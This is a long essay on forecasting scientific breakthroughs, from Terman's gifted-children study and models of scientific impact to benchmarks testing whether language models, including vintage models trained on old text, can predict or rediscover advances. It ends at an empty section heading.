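Forecasters have also tried to identify who will make breakthroughs. In 1921 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, began selecting Californian schoolchildren with very high IQ scores and following them through life. Simonton (2018), in a book extract in Nautilus, reports that the 1,528 children had an average IQ of 151. Many became professors, doctors or lawyers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two children Terman tested and turned down later won the physics prize, William Shockley in 1956 for the transistor (shared) and Luis Alvarez in 1968 for his work on elementary particles. Nature (2016) gives Shockley's childhood score as 129.

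In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) simulated Terman's selection from a population of 168,000 candidates. Their model allowed for errors in the test scores and for a relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. Terman was still unlikely to pick either laureate, mostly because laureates are so rare and he set the required score so high. His failure to pick them is therefore weak evidence that IQ tests are useless for finding genius, although people often cite it for that purpose.

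A rough calculation shows why. Terman accepted about 0.9 per cent of 168,000 children. If he had chosen at random, he would have had a 1.8 per cent chance of including at least one of the two future laureates. Even if his test had made a future laureate ten times as likely to be chosen as the average child, which would make it an extremely good test, his chance would have been only about 17 per cent.

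We can also measure this in bits. Two of the 168,000 children became laureates, or one in 84,000, so the surprisal of learning that a particular child will win is about 16.4 bits. A test result that makes winning ten times as likely removes 3.3 bits and leaves 13. The test would be informative, but anyone who used it to name a future laureate would still almost certainly be wrong.

Simonton points out that the most successful men in Terman's group had about the same IQs as the least successful. But they had all scored near the top, so their scores had little room to differ. In 1971, the psychologist Julian Stanley founded a later study of mathematically gifted children, using a test hard enough to tell them apart. Even within the top 1 per cent, those with higher scores at about thirteen later earned more doctorates and patents.

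Terman's student Catharine Cox worked backward from 301 famous dead people, having raters estimate their childhood IQs from biographies. More eminent people tended to have higher estimates, though the relationship was only moderate. She also rated 100 of them on 67 character traits, and persistence stood out. Her results are less convincing than Terman's as evidence about prediction, because biographers look for early signs of brilliance in people who turned out to be brilliant. For example, historians kept the letter in which four-year-old Francis Galton described what he could read because he later founded the study of genius.

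### When a scientist does her best work

Childhood tests are taken long before any breakthrough, so a forecaster who has a scientist's first twenty papers should do better. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) measured how much better in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They judged a paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years. Their main results come from 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years.

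Most of these physicists published their most-cited paper in the first two decades of their careers because they published more papers in those years. Each early paper was about as likely to be the most cited as each later one. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, keeping the publication dates fixed, the most-cited paper came at about the same ages as before. If a physicist writes two papers in one year and six in another, her most-cited paper is three times as likely to come in the second year.

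According to the random-impact rule proposed by Sinatra and colleagues, a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence they publish. Frank Wilczek won his Nobel Prize for his first published paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Under the rule, each of a physicist's 50 papers has a 2 per cent chance of being the most cited, so the surprisal of finding out which one it was is about 5.6 bits. If the rule holds, knowing only the order of the papers doesn't help a forecaster predict which one it will be.

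The rule doesn't mean that all scientists are equally likely to write an important paper. The researchers first tried a model in which every paper by every physicist drew its impact from the same distribution. It failed, because physicists whose other papers did well also had bigger hits than the model allowed. They then gave each scientist a constant, Q, and wrote the impact of a paper as

c₁₀ = Q × p,

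where c₁₀ is the number of citations after ten years and p is the luck of the project. Everyone draws p from the same distribution. To estimate Q, the researchers average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtract 0.92 and take the exponential. This amounts to dividing the citations of her typical paper by about 2.5. A physicist whose typical paper gets 20 citations has a Q of about 8, and one spectacular success hardly changes it.

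A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before she can expect her best one to get 30 citations. With a Q of 10 and the same number of papers, she can expect her best one to get 250. But luck matters more than Q for any single paper. By the model's estimates, luck (p) accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the logarithm of citations.

Q was fairly stable over a career, so it is useful for prediction. Sinatra and colleagues found that ranking physicists by Q put Nobel laureates nearer the top than ranking them by total citations or number of papers, even when Q was estimated from early papers only. They also used Q to predict each scientist's later h-index, the largest number h such that h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each. After 20 papers, the true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71 per cent of scientists,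 and after 50 papers for 81 per cent. If the errors were roughly normal, about 95 per cent should have fallen within that range, so the model's error estimates were too small.

The sample also leaves out everyone who quit. The main analysis covers 2,887 of the 236,884 physicists in the database, or about one in eighty. Sinatra and colleagues report similar results with looser criteria and in six other disciplines, but acknowledge that they had no data on young scientists who left after a few papers.

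Q may not measure ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references. Papers that already have citations then attract more, even if they are no better than others. The original version of this model contradicted the data, but the article reports that an improved version can reproduce the pattern that led Sinatra and colleagues to introduce Q. They themselves say that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something other than ability, and that they don't know how Q depends on a scientist's education or institution.

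The difference between lasting talent and lasting reputation matters a lot for predicting breakthroughs, because a famous physicist may collect citations for work that changes nothing. It matters less for predicting citations alone, since talent and reputation are equally useful for that.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the same kind of model to careers in film, music and books, with results consistent with those for science.

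### Hot streaks

The random-impact rule concerns only a person's best work. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, also looked at the second and third best. They measured artists' works by auction price, directors' films by audience rating and scientists' papers by citations. Each of a person's top three works, considered separately, could come at any point in the sequence. But the three tended to come much closer together than they did when the researchers shuffled the order of the works in each career.

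Their explanation is that most people have a limited period in which their work tends to be better. In the model, a person's works vary around a baseline that rises at a random point, stays higher for a few years and then falls back. Liu and colleagues found at least one such hot streak in about 90 per cent of artists and scientists and about 80 per cent of directors. Most people had only one. Hot streaks lasted between five and six years on average for artists and directors, and just under four for scientists. People didn't produce more work than usual during a hot streak.

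Sinatra and colleagues had looked for a rise in impact around each physicist's best paper and found none, though they warned that other measures might detect one. Both findings can help a forecaster. She has little evidence about when a scientist's first big success will come, but once it has, she should raise the probability of another one soon.

Some of the same researchers later looked for signs that a streak was about to begin. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) reports that streaks tend to start when people who have been trying many different subjects or styles settle on one. Neither experimenting nor specialising was enough alone. This pattern could help predict when a streak will start, but the researchers found it by looking back from streaks they had already identified. A forecaster would also need to know how often people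 make the same change without a streak following.

### Predicting the effect of published work

Forecasting gets easier once the work exists. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) models a paper's citation history with three numbers, for how attractive the paper is to other scientists, how soon citations arrive and how quickly they die away. The total number of citations it will ever receive depends only on the first of these, its fitness λ:

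c∞ = 30 × (e^λ − 1).

A paper with a λ of 1 ends up with about 52 citations, and one with a λ of 2 ends up with about 192. But a forecaster has to estimate λ from the citations the paper receives in its first years, so she is predicting a discovery's later effect from its earlier effect. She can't use the model to estimate λ for a paper nobody has written.

Even a finished discovery can have no effect for a long time. Merton observed that scientists often overlook a new result until someone finds it again. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists took little notice until three of them reported similar results in 1900. Merton thought multiple independent discoveries were useful because scientists are less likely to miss a result that several people announce.

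### How hindsight distorts the record

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who knew how things had turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how that knowledge affects judgement. He described a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal to people and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, compared with about 57 per cent among those who believed that the British had won. Hindsight reduced the surprisal of a British victory from about 1.6 bits to 0.8.

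We can't apply that figure directly to the history of science, but the effect must influence a physicist who says that special relativity was in the air in 1905. Discoverers also have reputations to protect. Merton found that when a biography describes a scientist as indifferent to priority, a dispute over priority usually turns up a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to such matters, then about twenty pages later printed a letter in which Halsted claimed to have been about six years ahead of a rival.

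The choice of cases probably distorts the record more than faulty judgement does. Under Simonton's model with a mean of 1, two or more people find 264 of every 1,000 ideas. To a historian who collects these multiples, they will all look inevitable, although the same conditions left 368 other ideas undiscovered. Someone who reads only about Neptune will think better of Le Verrier's method than someone who also reads about Vulcan.

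Selective memory can also make discovery look less predictable than it was. People remember Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in 1933 because Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, but they tend to forget the many times an expert called something impractical and was right.

The best protection against hindsight is a forecast written down before the event. Examples include Mazur's article on Fermat's theorem and Mendeleev's predictions for gallium. To learn how reliable such forecasts are, we would need all the ones that experts made, including the failures, with probabilities attached, but historians rarely have such complete records.

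### What a forecaster could have known

The historical case for predicting that a breakthrough will happen is strongest when many capable people are working on a problem they can already state, with the tools they seem to need. Multiples, in which several people independently make the same discovery, show that these conditions often produce discoveries, though we can't say how often because we lack a record of the failures. When a breakthrough depends on a new tool, the tool's arrival can also narrow down the date, as the telescope's did for the discovery of sunspots. Without such a clue, the gaps between independent discoveries on Ogburn and Thomas's list are too wide to help much with dating.

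A forecaster can predict who will make a breakthrough better than chance, especially once the candidates have published many papers, but any one person she names will probably not make it. She can more reliably predict how many people in a large group will succeed. About 5 per cent of the physicists whom Sinatra and colleagues studied wrote a paper that gathered at least 200 citations in ten years. Among another 1,000 physicists with similar careers, a forecaster could reasonably expect about fifty to write such a paper, though she couldn't say what most of them would write about.

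## How well AI models forecast scientific advances

Historians rarely have a complete set of forecasts written down before the event, but researchers can now collect one from language models. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing is meant to appear in its training text. If the cutoff is August 2025, researchers can ask the model about advances published that December and score every answer, so they count the failures as well as the successes. (With a vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, they can do the same for much older discoveries.)

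The method has two weaknesses. Scientists often post a paper online months before a journal publishes it, so a model may already have read a result that looks new. The questions also have to be written after the advance by someone who knows what it was, so their wording can reveal part of the idea. For example, number theorists who read the question "Will anyone use Iwasawa theory to prove Fermat's theorem by 1995?" in 1990 would have learned of a tool that was missing from Mazur's list.

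In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues used an early version of the method with a much simpler kind of model, trained on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. The model represented each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts got similar lists. They ranked materials by how similar their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes a material that turns heat into electricity. Using only abstracts from before a given year, they looked at the fifty top-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Within five years, scientists were about eight times as likely to study one of these as a thermoelectric as they were to study a randomly chosen unstudied material. In Boden's terms the model predicted combinations, since both the materials and the concept of a thermoelectric were already in the literature.

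In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test using pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with altered results. The researchers counted a model as choosing the version with the lower average surprisal per word. Language models picked the real abstract about 81 per cent of the time and human experts about 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Both versions described the same experiment, so the test did not require predicting that someone would run it. More recent tests also require predicting whether an advance will happen, when, and by what method.

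### Four kinds of question about each advance

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines. The natural-science advances come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances come from leaderboards and lists of popular papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from the abstracts, and another model and human reviewers checked them. To reduce the problem of drafts circulating before publication, the researchers dated each paper by its first appearance in any of several databases.

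One of the advances, from December 2025, concerns the receptor through which morphine relieves pain. Scientists found that a drug favouring one direction of a chemical exchange at this receptor made morphine and fentanyl work better in mice, without increasing fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. Wu and colleagues put four kinds of question about it to GPT-5.4, whose knowledge cutoff was August 2025:

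1. Will anyone show this by December 2025? GPT-5.4 answered no. It answered yes to an altered version in which such drugs did not improve pain relief.
2. Which of four approaches is most likely to succeed? It chose the wrong one.
3. When will it happen? It answered November 2029, almost four years too late.
4. What method could solve the problem? It proposed designing drugs with a statistical model of the receptor.

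GPT-5.4 did better than this on most multiple-choice questions. Its results for advances before and after its cutoff were:

| Type of question | Guessing | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Choice of four approaches | 25% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Proposed method (out of 10) | – | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| Date (out of 1) | – | 0.23 | 0.27 |

All six models beat guessing on the multiple-choice questions, though the weakest, LLaMA 3.3, scored only 43.4 per cent. None did much better than chance on the yes-or-no questions.

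### What the yes-or-no score measures

The scores near 50 per cent do not show that nobody could have predicted whether these advances would happen, because they were not simply a result of the advances lying in the future. GPT-5.4 did no better on advances from before its cutoff than on later ones, though it had probably read about some of the earlier ones. Of the three other models tested on advances from both sides of their cutoffs, two scored slightly higher on the later ones.

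The altered claims may be partly to blame. Wu and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on true claims with its accuracy on altered ones, and they marked an altered claim false if the abstract did not support it. For example, one paper reported that interactions between metal atoms dominate the behaviour of certain catalysts. The altered version added "for particle sizes below 2 nm". Wu and colleagues marked it false because the abstract did not mention that size, but the finding might well hold for particles that small.

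In a separate experiment on 500 advances, the researchers let four models search the web without restriction. GPT-5.4 still scored only 59.9 per cent on the yes-or-no questions, and the best of the four scored 77.9 per cent. GPT-5.4's other error measures imply that it accepted nearly all the true claims and most of the altered ones. Because GPT-5.4 could look up what had happened, its errors here were not failures of prediction.

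The article's text puts the models' yes-or-no accuracy between 43.5 and 52.6 per cent, but the lowest value in its table is 45.3. Either way, the scores are close to chance. They give true and altered claims equal weight, so always answering no would score exactly 50 per cent. The article says that the models did worse than this strategy, but its comparison is more misleading than the mismatched figures because it uses the strategy's raw accuracy. That is 57 per cent, since 3,656 of the 6,411 questions contain altered claims. With equal weighting, GPT-5.4 was about one point behind the strategy rather than eight.

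People did better than GPT-4o on questions about 100 advances in AI when given the same background material. They answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 per cent for the model, and 67 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 40 per cent. This shows that the questions can be answered, but not that anyone could have answered them beforehand, because many of the advances had already happened when the participants took the test. They were told to skip any advances they recognised, but someone who has followed AI may know that an approach caught on without recognising the paper. GPT-4o is also a much weaker model than GPT-5.4.

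### Why forecasts of dates look late

For advances made after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 predicted dates that were 9.5 months too late on average. This average understates the size of its errors, because early and late guesses partly cancel out. It was off by more than two years for 45.6 per cent of the advances. The date score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1, an error of seven months about 0.5 and an error of two years about 0.09. GPT-5.4 scored 0.27, the same as a forecaster who missed every date by thirteen months.

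All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are too conservative. But the test includes only advances that have already happened, so even an ideal forecaster's dates would be too late on average. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 possible advances will arrive at an even rate over the next ten years. A forecaster knows this but can't tell which will come first, so she predicts that each will arrive in five years, the middle of the range. After one year, researchers check her forecasts for the ten that have arrived. All ten forecasts are at least four years too late, although her beliefs about the timing were exactly right. The test leaves out the other ninety advances, many of which she dated too early.

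The same problem affects a comparison in the article. A rule that assigns every advance the average date of the advances after GPT-5.4's cutoff scores 0.857, far above the model's score. But those advances all fell within about seven months, and a forecaster would have to know that to use the rule.

To avoid this, researchers have to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and Wu and colleagues have begun to do so. They asked the models when an AI system would score 83 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer on which the best score in April 2026 was 79.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83 per cent in May, sooner than any of the models had predicted. This is better evidence that the models underestimate the pace of progress, though it is only one case, and AI benchmarks may not be typical of science.

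On 123 advances made after its cutoff, GPT-5.4's date score rose from 0.24 to 0.31 when it could search material from before the cutoff, and to 0.75 when it could also search later material. The model may have used the earlier material badly, or that material may have lacked most of what the model needed. For example, no paper published in 1990 would have revealed that Wiles was working on Fermat's Last Theorem.

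### Recognising an idea and producing one

GPT-5.4 answered 79.2 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, the most impressive result in CUSP, but the list of options already provided most of the information needed. The forecaster described earlier could imagine 1,024 equally likely routes to a proof. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information, and a list of four that includes it provides 8 of them. If she then picks the right option 79.2 per cent of the time, and her probabilities reflect this, her average surprisal is about 1.1 bits, so her own judgement has supplied about 0.9 of the remaining 2 bits. The wording of the options may also help, since the right one comes from a real abstract and GPT-4o made up the others.

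Producing an idea is much harder. When the models had to propose a method themselves, another AI model scored the proposals for specificity, novelty, feasibility and alignment. GPT-5.4's proposals were far more specific than GPT-4o's (6.2 out of 10, compared with 2.9) but only a little better aligned (3.3, compared with 2.2). The article defines alignment as addressing the stated problem in one place and as matching the published method in another, so we can't tell from a low score exactly how far a proposal was from what scientists did.

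*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the production of ideas more directly, using about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. A model reads the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that a real paper relied on most, then tries to predict the real paper's title and abstract. A second model compares the prediction with the real title and abstract and gives a score from 1 to 10.

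GPT-5 scored 5.64 out of 10 on average, or 5.86 when it could also search the earlier literature. Copying one of the earlier papers scored 4.31, and a paraphrase of the true abstract scored 10. GPT-5 therefore covered about 23 per cent of the distance between those two scores, or 27 per cent with search. The later GPT-5.2 did no better, scoring 5.60.

Some individual predictions were very close. In September 2025 researchers reported that a direction in a language model's internal activity indicates when a question can't be answered from the text provided. They used it to detect such questions and to make the model decline them. GPT-5 with search, whose cutoff was a year earlier, had proposed looking for a direction of this kind, testing it on several datasets and using it to make models abstain. The proposal scored 9 out of 10. Ajith and colleagues chose this example as an illustration,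 so it doesn't show how often such predictions succeed. It does show that a model can state most of the content of a new idea before reading the paper, which MacIntyre would count as having the idea first.

The model also received an important clue, the list of papers the real authors had built on. In another task, the researchers named only the authors and asked their systems to rank earlier papers by how likely the authors were to rely on them. For a paper with three main sources, they would check the top three guesses. The best systems got only about 6 or 7 per cent of these guesses right. *GIANTS* (2026), which covers 17,000 sets of papers in eight fields, gives models a clue similar to the first one. It shows them the papers that led to a later paper and asks for the later paper's central insight. Success when the sources are given shows that a model can combine them, but a forecaster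 would also have to find them.

These results don't cover the newest models. According to *RAP* (2026), OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September. *Reconstruction* (2026) tested some models newer than GPT-5.4 on recovering a paper's idea from the works in its bibliography. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro 12.8, compared with 8.9 for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 scored 11.2 on 333 papers from after 16 February 2026, which it was less likely to have seen in training. The drop from 12.8 is within the margins of error, so there is no clear sign that the model was mainly relying on memorized papers. But these scores have no simple equivalent in CUSP or PreScience, so they don't show how much closer the newer models come to stating a future idea.

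### Why vague ideas come true

Comparing each forecast with one paper may be too strict, because a good idea might appear in a different paper. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each forecast with a whole field. It covers 52 machine learning topics at twelve monthly cutoffs, for a total of 624 cases. In each case, a model proposed up to five ideas, and another model checked whether any paper from roughly the next four months matched them.

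Given up to twenty recent abstracts, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 48.7 per cent of cases. When it first condensed up to sixty extracts into a paragraph and worked from that, the share rose to 75.6 per cent. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, reached 95.4 per cent with the same method.

It would be surprising if the small model understood machine learning so much better. Its ideas may have matched later papers more often because they were more general. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each idea was, from 0 to 12, without showing it the later papers. GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.6 and Qwen2.5-14B's 6.5. The most general ideas matched a later paper 40.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.5 per cent for the most specific.

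A general idea covers many possible papers, so it is more likely to match one of them. "Someone will make language models better at retrieving documents" would have had a surprisal close to zero in any month of 2025. A fair score would give more credit for matches that were less likely beforehand. Qwen2.5-14B kept its lead when the researchers required a closer match, but they point out that general ideas still have an advantage because they can closely match many papers.

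Two further problems make the percentages hard to interpret. The models may have seen some of the later papers in training. In an earlier version of the study, eight people who judged whether ideas matched papers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

### Which idea will work

Scientists also want to know which of their existing ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested models on 11,488 pairs of ideas from language-processing leaderboards. Models had to pick the idea in each pair that had scored higher on the benchmark. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

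GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent. Qwen3-8B, a model with only 8 billion parameters, initially scored no better than guessing, but it scored 77.1 per cent after training on some of the pairs. This is good evidence that past results contain patterns a model can learn. It is weaker evidence that a model can forecast, because the training and test ideas came from the same years. The model could have learned in training that a family of methods had outperformed others, then applied this to earlier ideas in the test.

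Mule and colleagues also tried 705 pairs from other areas of AI, with results published in 2024 or later. The trained model's score fell to 45.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0. Since both the dates and the subjects had changed, we can't tell how much of the drop came from each. Another version of the trained model generated reasons for its choices. Sometimes the reason was that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. That rule is useless for choosing between two new ideas, though it may be sensible for guessing past winners.

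Laboratory experiments seem to be harder to forecast. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 tasks drawn from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, whether or not they rated the outcome as predictable. Human experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they thought most predictable. A scientist could therefore use the experts' ratings of predictability, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

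### Authors, attention and a simulated year

Ajith and colleagues also tested predictions that don't require stating an idea. Given a paper's first author, their best system found the other authors with about 34 per cent accuracy, on a measure like the one used for earlier papers. Ranking people by how often they had worked with the first author gave 28 per cent. Most of the system's success therefore came from scientists' tendency to keep working with the same people.

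Once a paper existed, the best system could predict its citations over the next year moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53 between predicted and actual rankings. For whole topics, a simple rule based on recent citations had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual changes in 202 topics' shares of papers, but it badly misjudged the size of those changes. Another rule, based on the authors' past success, predicted the size better but accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation.

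Finally, the researchers combined several of these predictions to simulate a year of AI research. Each day the system chose teams of authors and earlier papers for them to build on, and GPT-5 wrote the abstracts, which later simulated papers could use. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period. As the year went on, they became more like earlier simulated papers, while their similarity to the literature that existed at the start stayed about the same. The simulated authors and sources were more varied than the real ones, so the lack of variety seems to come from the ideas GPT-5 wrote.

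## Whether models can reach known breakthroughs from earlier knowledge

Researchers can also test whether a vintage model, which is trained only on older text, can reach a breakthrough that has already happened. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

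If a model given only what was known in 1911 wrote down Einstein's equations, that would mean physicists at the time already had the facts and concepts they needed and lacked only the reasoning, as geometers did before Morley found his theorem. This would support the view that breakthroughs are surprising only because people lack the facts, concepts or reasoning needed to foresee them.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be too weak to find a theory that was within reach. Suppose (with invented numbers) we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the theory was within reach of the 1911 literature. If a strong model would find a reachable theory 80 per cent of the time, its failure lowers our estimate to 17 per cent. If a weak model would find it only 2 per cent of the time, its failure lowers our estimate only to 49.5 per cent.

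### Rules for an Einstein test

*The Einstein Test* (2025), a proposal by David Benrimoh and colleagues, extends the idea to other celebrated discoveries. The version they published in May 2026 works roughly as follows:

1. Developers submit the design of their system and explain how they train it.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge that came before it, leaving out everything later.
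3. The testers give the system a problem that scientists faced at the time, such as the behaviour of light, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.
4. Experts act as research assistants, supplying the results of any experiment that was feasible at the time.

The test ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory or better than it. The proposal doesn't specify how long the system may run or how many breakthroughs it has to reach.

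Step 3 is difficult to do fairly, because setting the problem already tells the system that the problem is worth working on. Einstein chose to work on gravity even though Planck had warned him that he wouldn't succeed. A system that works on gravity because a committee chose it doesn't have to make that decision.

The cutoff date also matters a great deal. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes giving theories a higher prior probability when they conflict with fewer accepted principles. This prior strongly disfavours general relativity under the principles accepted in 1900. It favours general relativity over Newton's theory under the principles of special relativity, because Newton's gravity acts instantly and special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. The article acknowledges that this is a reconstruction and that Einstein didn't reason this way.

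Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 is later still. In 1907 Einstein published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and he returned to it in 1911. So a complete library from the end of 1911 would contain the main physical idea of general relativity, though in German. A model that had read it would already have the starting point, but would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein four more years. A cutoff of 1900 would be a much harder test because the model would have to find both.

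Testers can use an unpublished discovery instead of a historical one. In 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues gave Google's AI co-scientist a short introduction to the problem of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It proposed the explanation they had found but not yet published. However, they had published part of the answer two years earlier.

### Training a model on old text

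To test whether a model could reach relativity from earlier physics, researchers need one that doesn't already know relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that telling a current model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it. Several groups have therefore trained "vintage" models from scratch, using only text from before a cutoff date.

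Levine and colleagues released one called talkie in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Its developers had hoped to release a model on the level of GPT-3 by the summer, but in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

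Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, because relativity was famous long before 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind the photocopier.

So far they have reported results on a much easier task, in which they showed vintage models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie correctly wrote the function that decodes it, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. This is some evidence that a model can apply an idea such as reversing an operation to material unlike anything it has read, but inventing the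 computer would be far harder.

A vintage model is also weaker than a modern one of the same size. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages with the same amount of computation, and it did better on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Part of the rest may come from scanning errors. In a separate experiment, models trained on old books transcribed by conventional software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning of the software's transcriptions raised this to about 70 per cent.

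TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, is the vintage model with the best date for Hassabis's test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text (*A Language Model from 1913*). Nearly 98 per cent of these tokens come from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13 per cent come from a dedicated collection of scientific papers. The Harvard books cover science too, but Einstein and his rivals published mostly in German and French. If TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, that wouldn't show that the theory was out of reach for someone who had read their papers.

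### What surprise at later events measures

Levine and colleagues also tested how well talkie predicted descriptions of historical events. They calculated the model's surprisal, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Average surprisal rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

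The rise could partly reflect new names and words rather than less predictable events, because the surprisal of a description depends on its wording as well as on the event. For example, a report of the first Moon landing that mentions NASA and astronauts would have a higher surprisal under a 1930 model than one saying that two American travellers had walked on the Moon.

Luo and colleagues did something similar with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprisal rose around the cutoff dates of the vintage models they plotted, but stayed roughly flat for the modern model Llama 3.1. This comparison shows that later events aren't simply described in more difficult language, but it can't show whether the rise comes from new vocabulary or from the events themselves, because Llama's training data covers both. The scored text also included the year of each event, so some of the rise may come from dates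 that are rare in a vintage model's training data.

They also found that old-fashioned wording affects accuracy on everyday multiple-choice questions. When they rewrote the questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Talkie's score barely changed, so style may matter less for it than for smaller vintage models.

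A better measure would compare true and false descriptions that use the same words, much as BrainBench did with neuroscience abstracts. "Truman defeated Dewey" and "Dewey defeated Truman" contain the same unfamiliar names, so the difference in surprisal would depend more on which result the model predicted for the 1948 election.

### Leaks

A vintage model is useful only if its training text contains nothing from after its cutoff. This is difficult to ensure because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

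Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information in TypewriterLM to periodicals. Library records sometimes date a whole series by its first volume, so the date filter let in later volumes. As a result, a model with an intended cutoff of 1913 could produce text about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

They also asked the models directly about events after their cutoffs. Talkie showed real knowledge of 0.9 per cent of 1,025 later events, or about nine, and TypewriterLM of at most 0.6 per cent of 1,168. This test would miss some leaked facts, because the models often can't recall events in their training data. By the same standard, talkie showed knowledge of only 53 per cent of events from before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM of about 20 per cent. Even a low rate of leakage is worrying for an Einstein test, since a single modern footnote could state that gravity is the curvature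 of spacetime.

Training a model to hold a conversation can cause leaks too. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it, and they say this inevitably influenced its behaviour. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by limiting the answers in TypewriterLM's conversational training to words from the old passages they were based on, plus a few common function words.

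### A pre-1900 model on light and gravity

Michael Hla, an independent developer, has tried the relativity test. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900, gave it observations from landmark physics experiments and asked it to explain them. In some answers the model stated that light comes in definite quantities of energy, and in others it suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Einstein used the first idea in 1905 to explain how light knocks electrons out of metal, and the second as his starting point for general relativity.

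Hla himself thought the model was too small for serious reasoning and claimed only that it showed glimpses of intuition. He also knew which observations had mattered, so the prompts gave the model some of what physicists had to work out for themselves. Luo and colleagues report that the model learned to follow instructions from answers freely written by a modern language model, which could have passed on modern ways of describing physics. It also gave fully correct accounts of only 5.6 per cent of the pre-1900 events they asked about.

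A sentence about gravity and acceleration is also much less than equations that predict how Mercury moves. The answers show at most that a model can state part of a breakthrough when someone else has chosen the evidence. We would learn more from knowing how often the model gave correct answers and how often it gave confident wrong ones.

### Hiding the names

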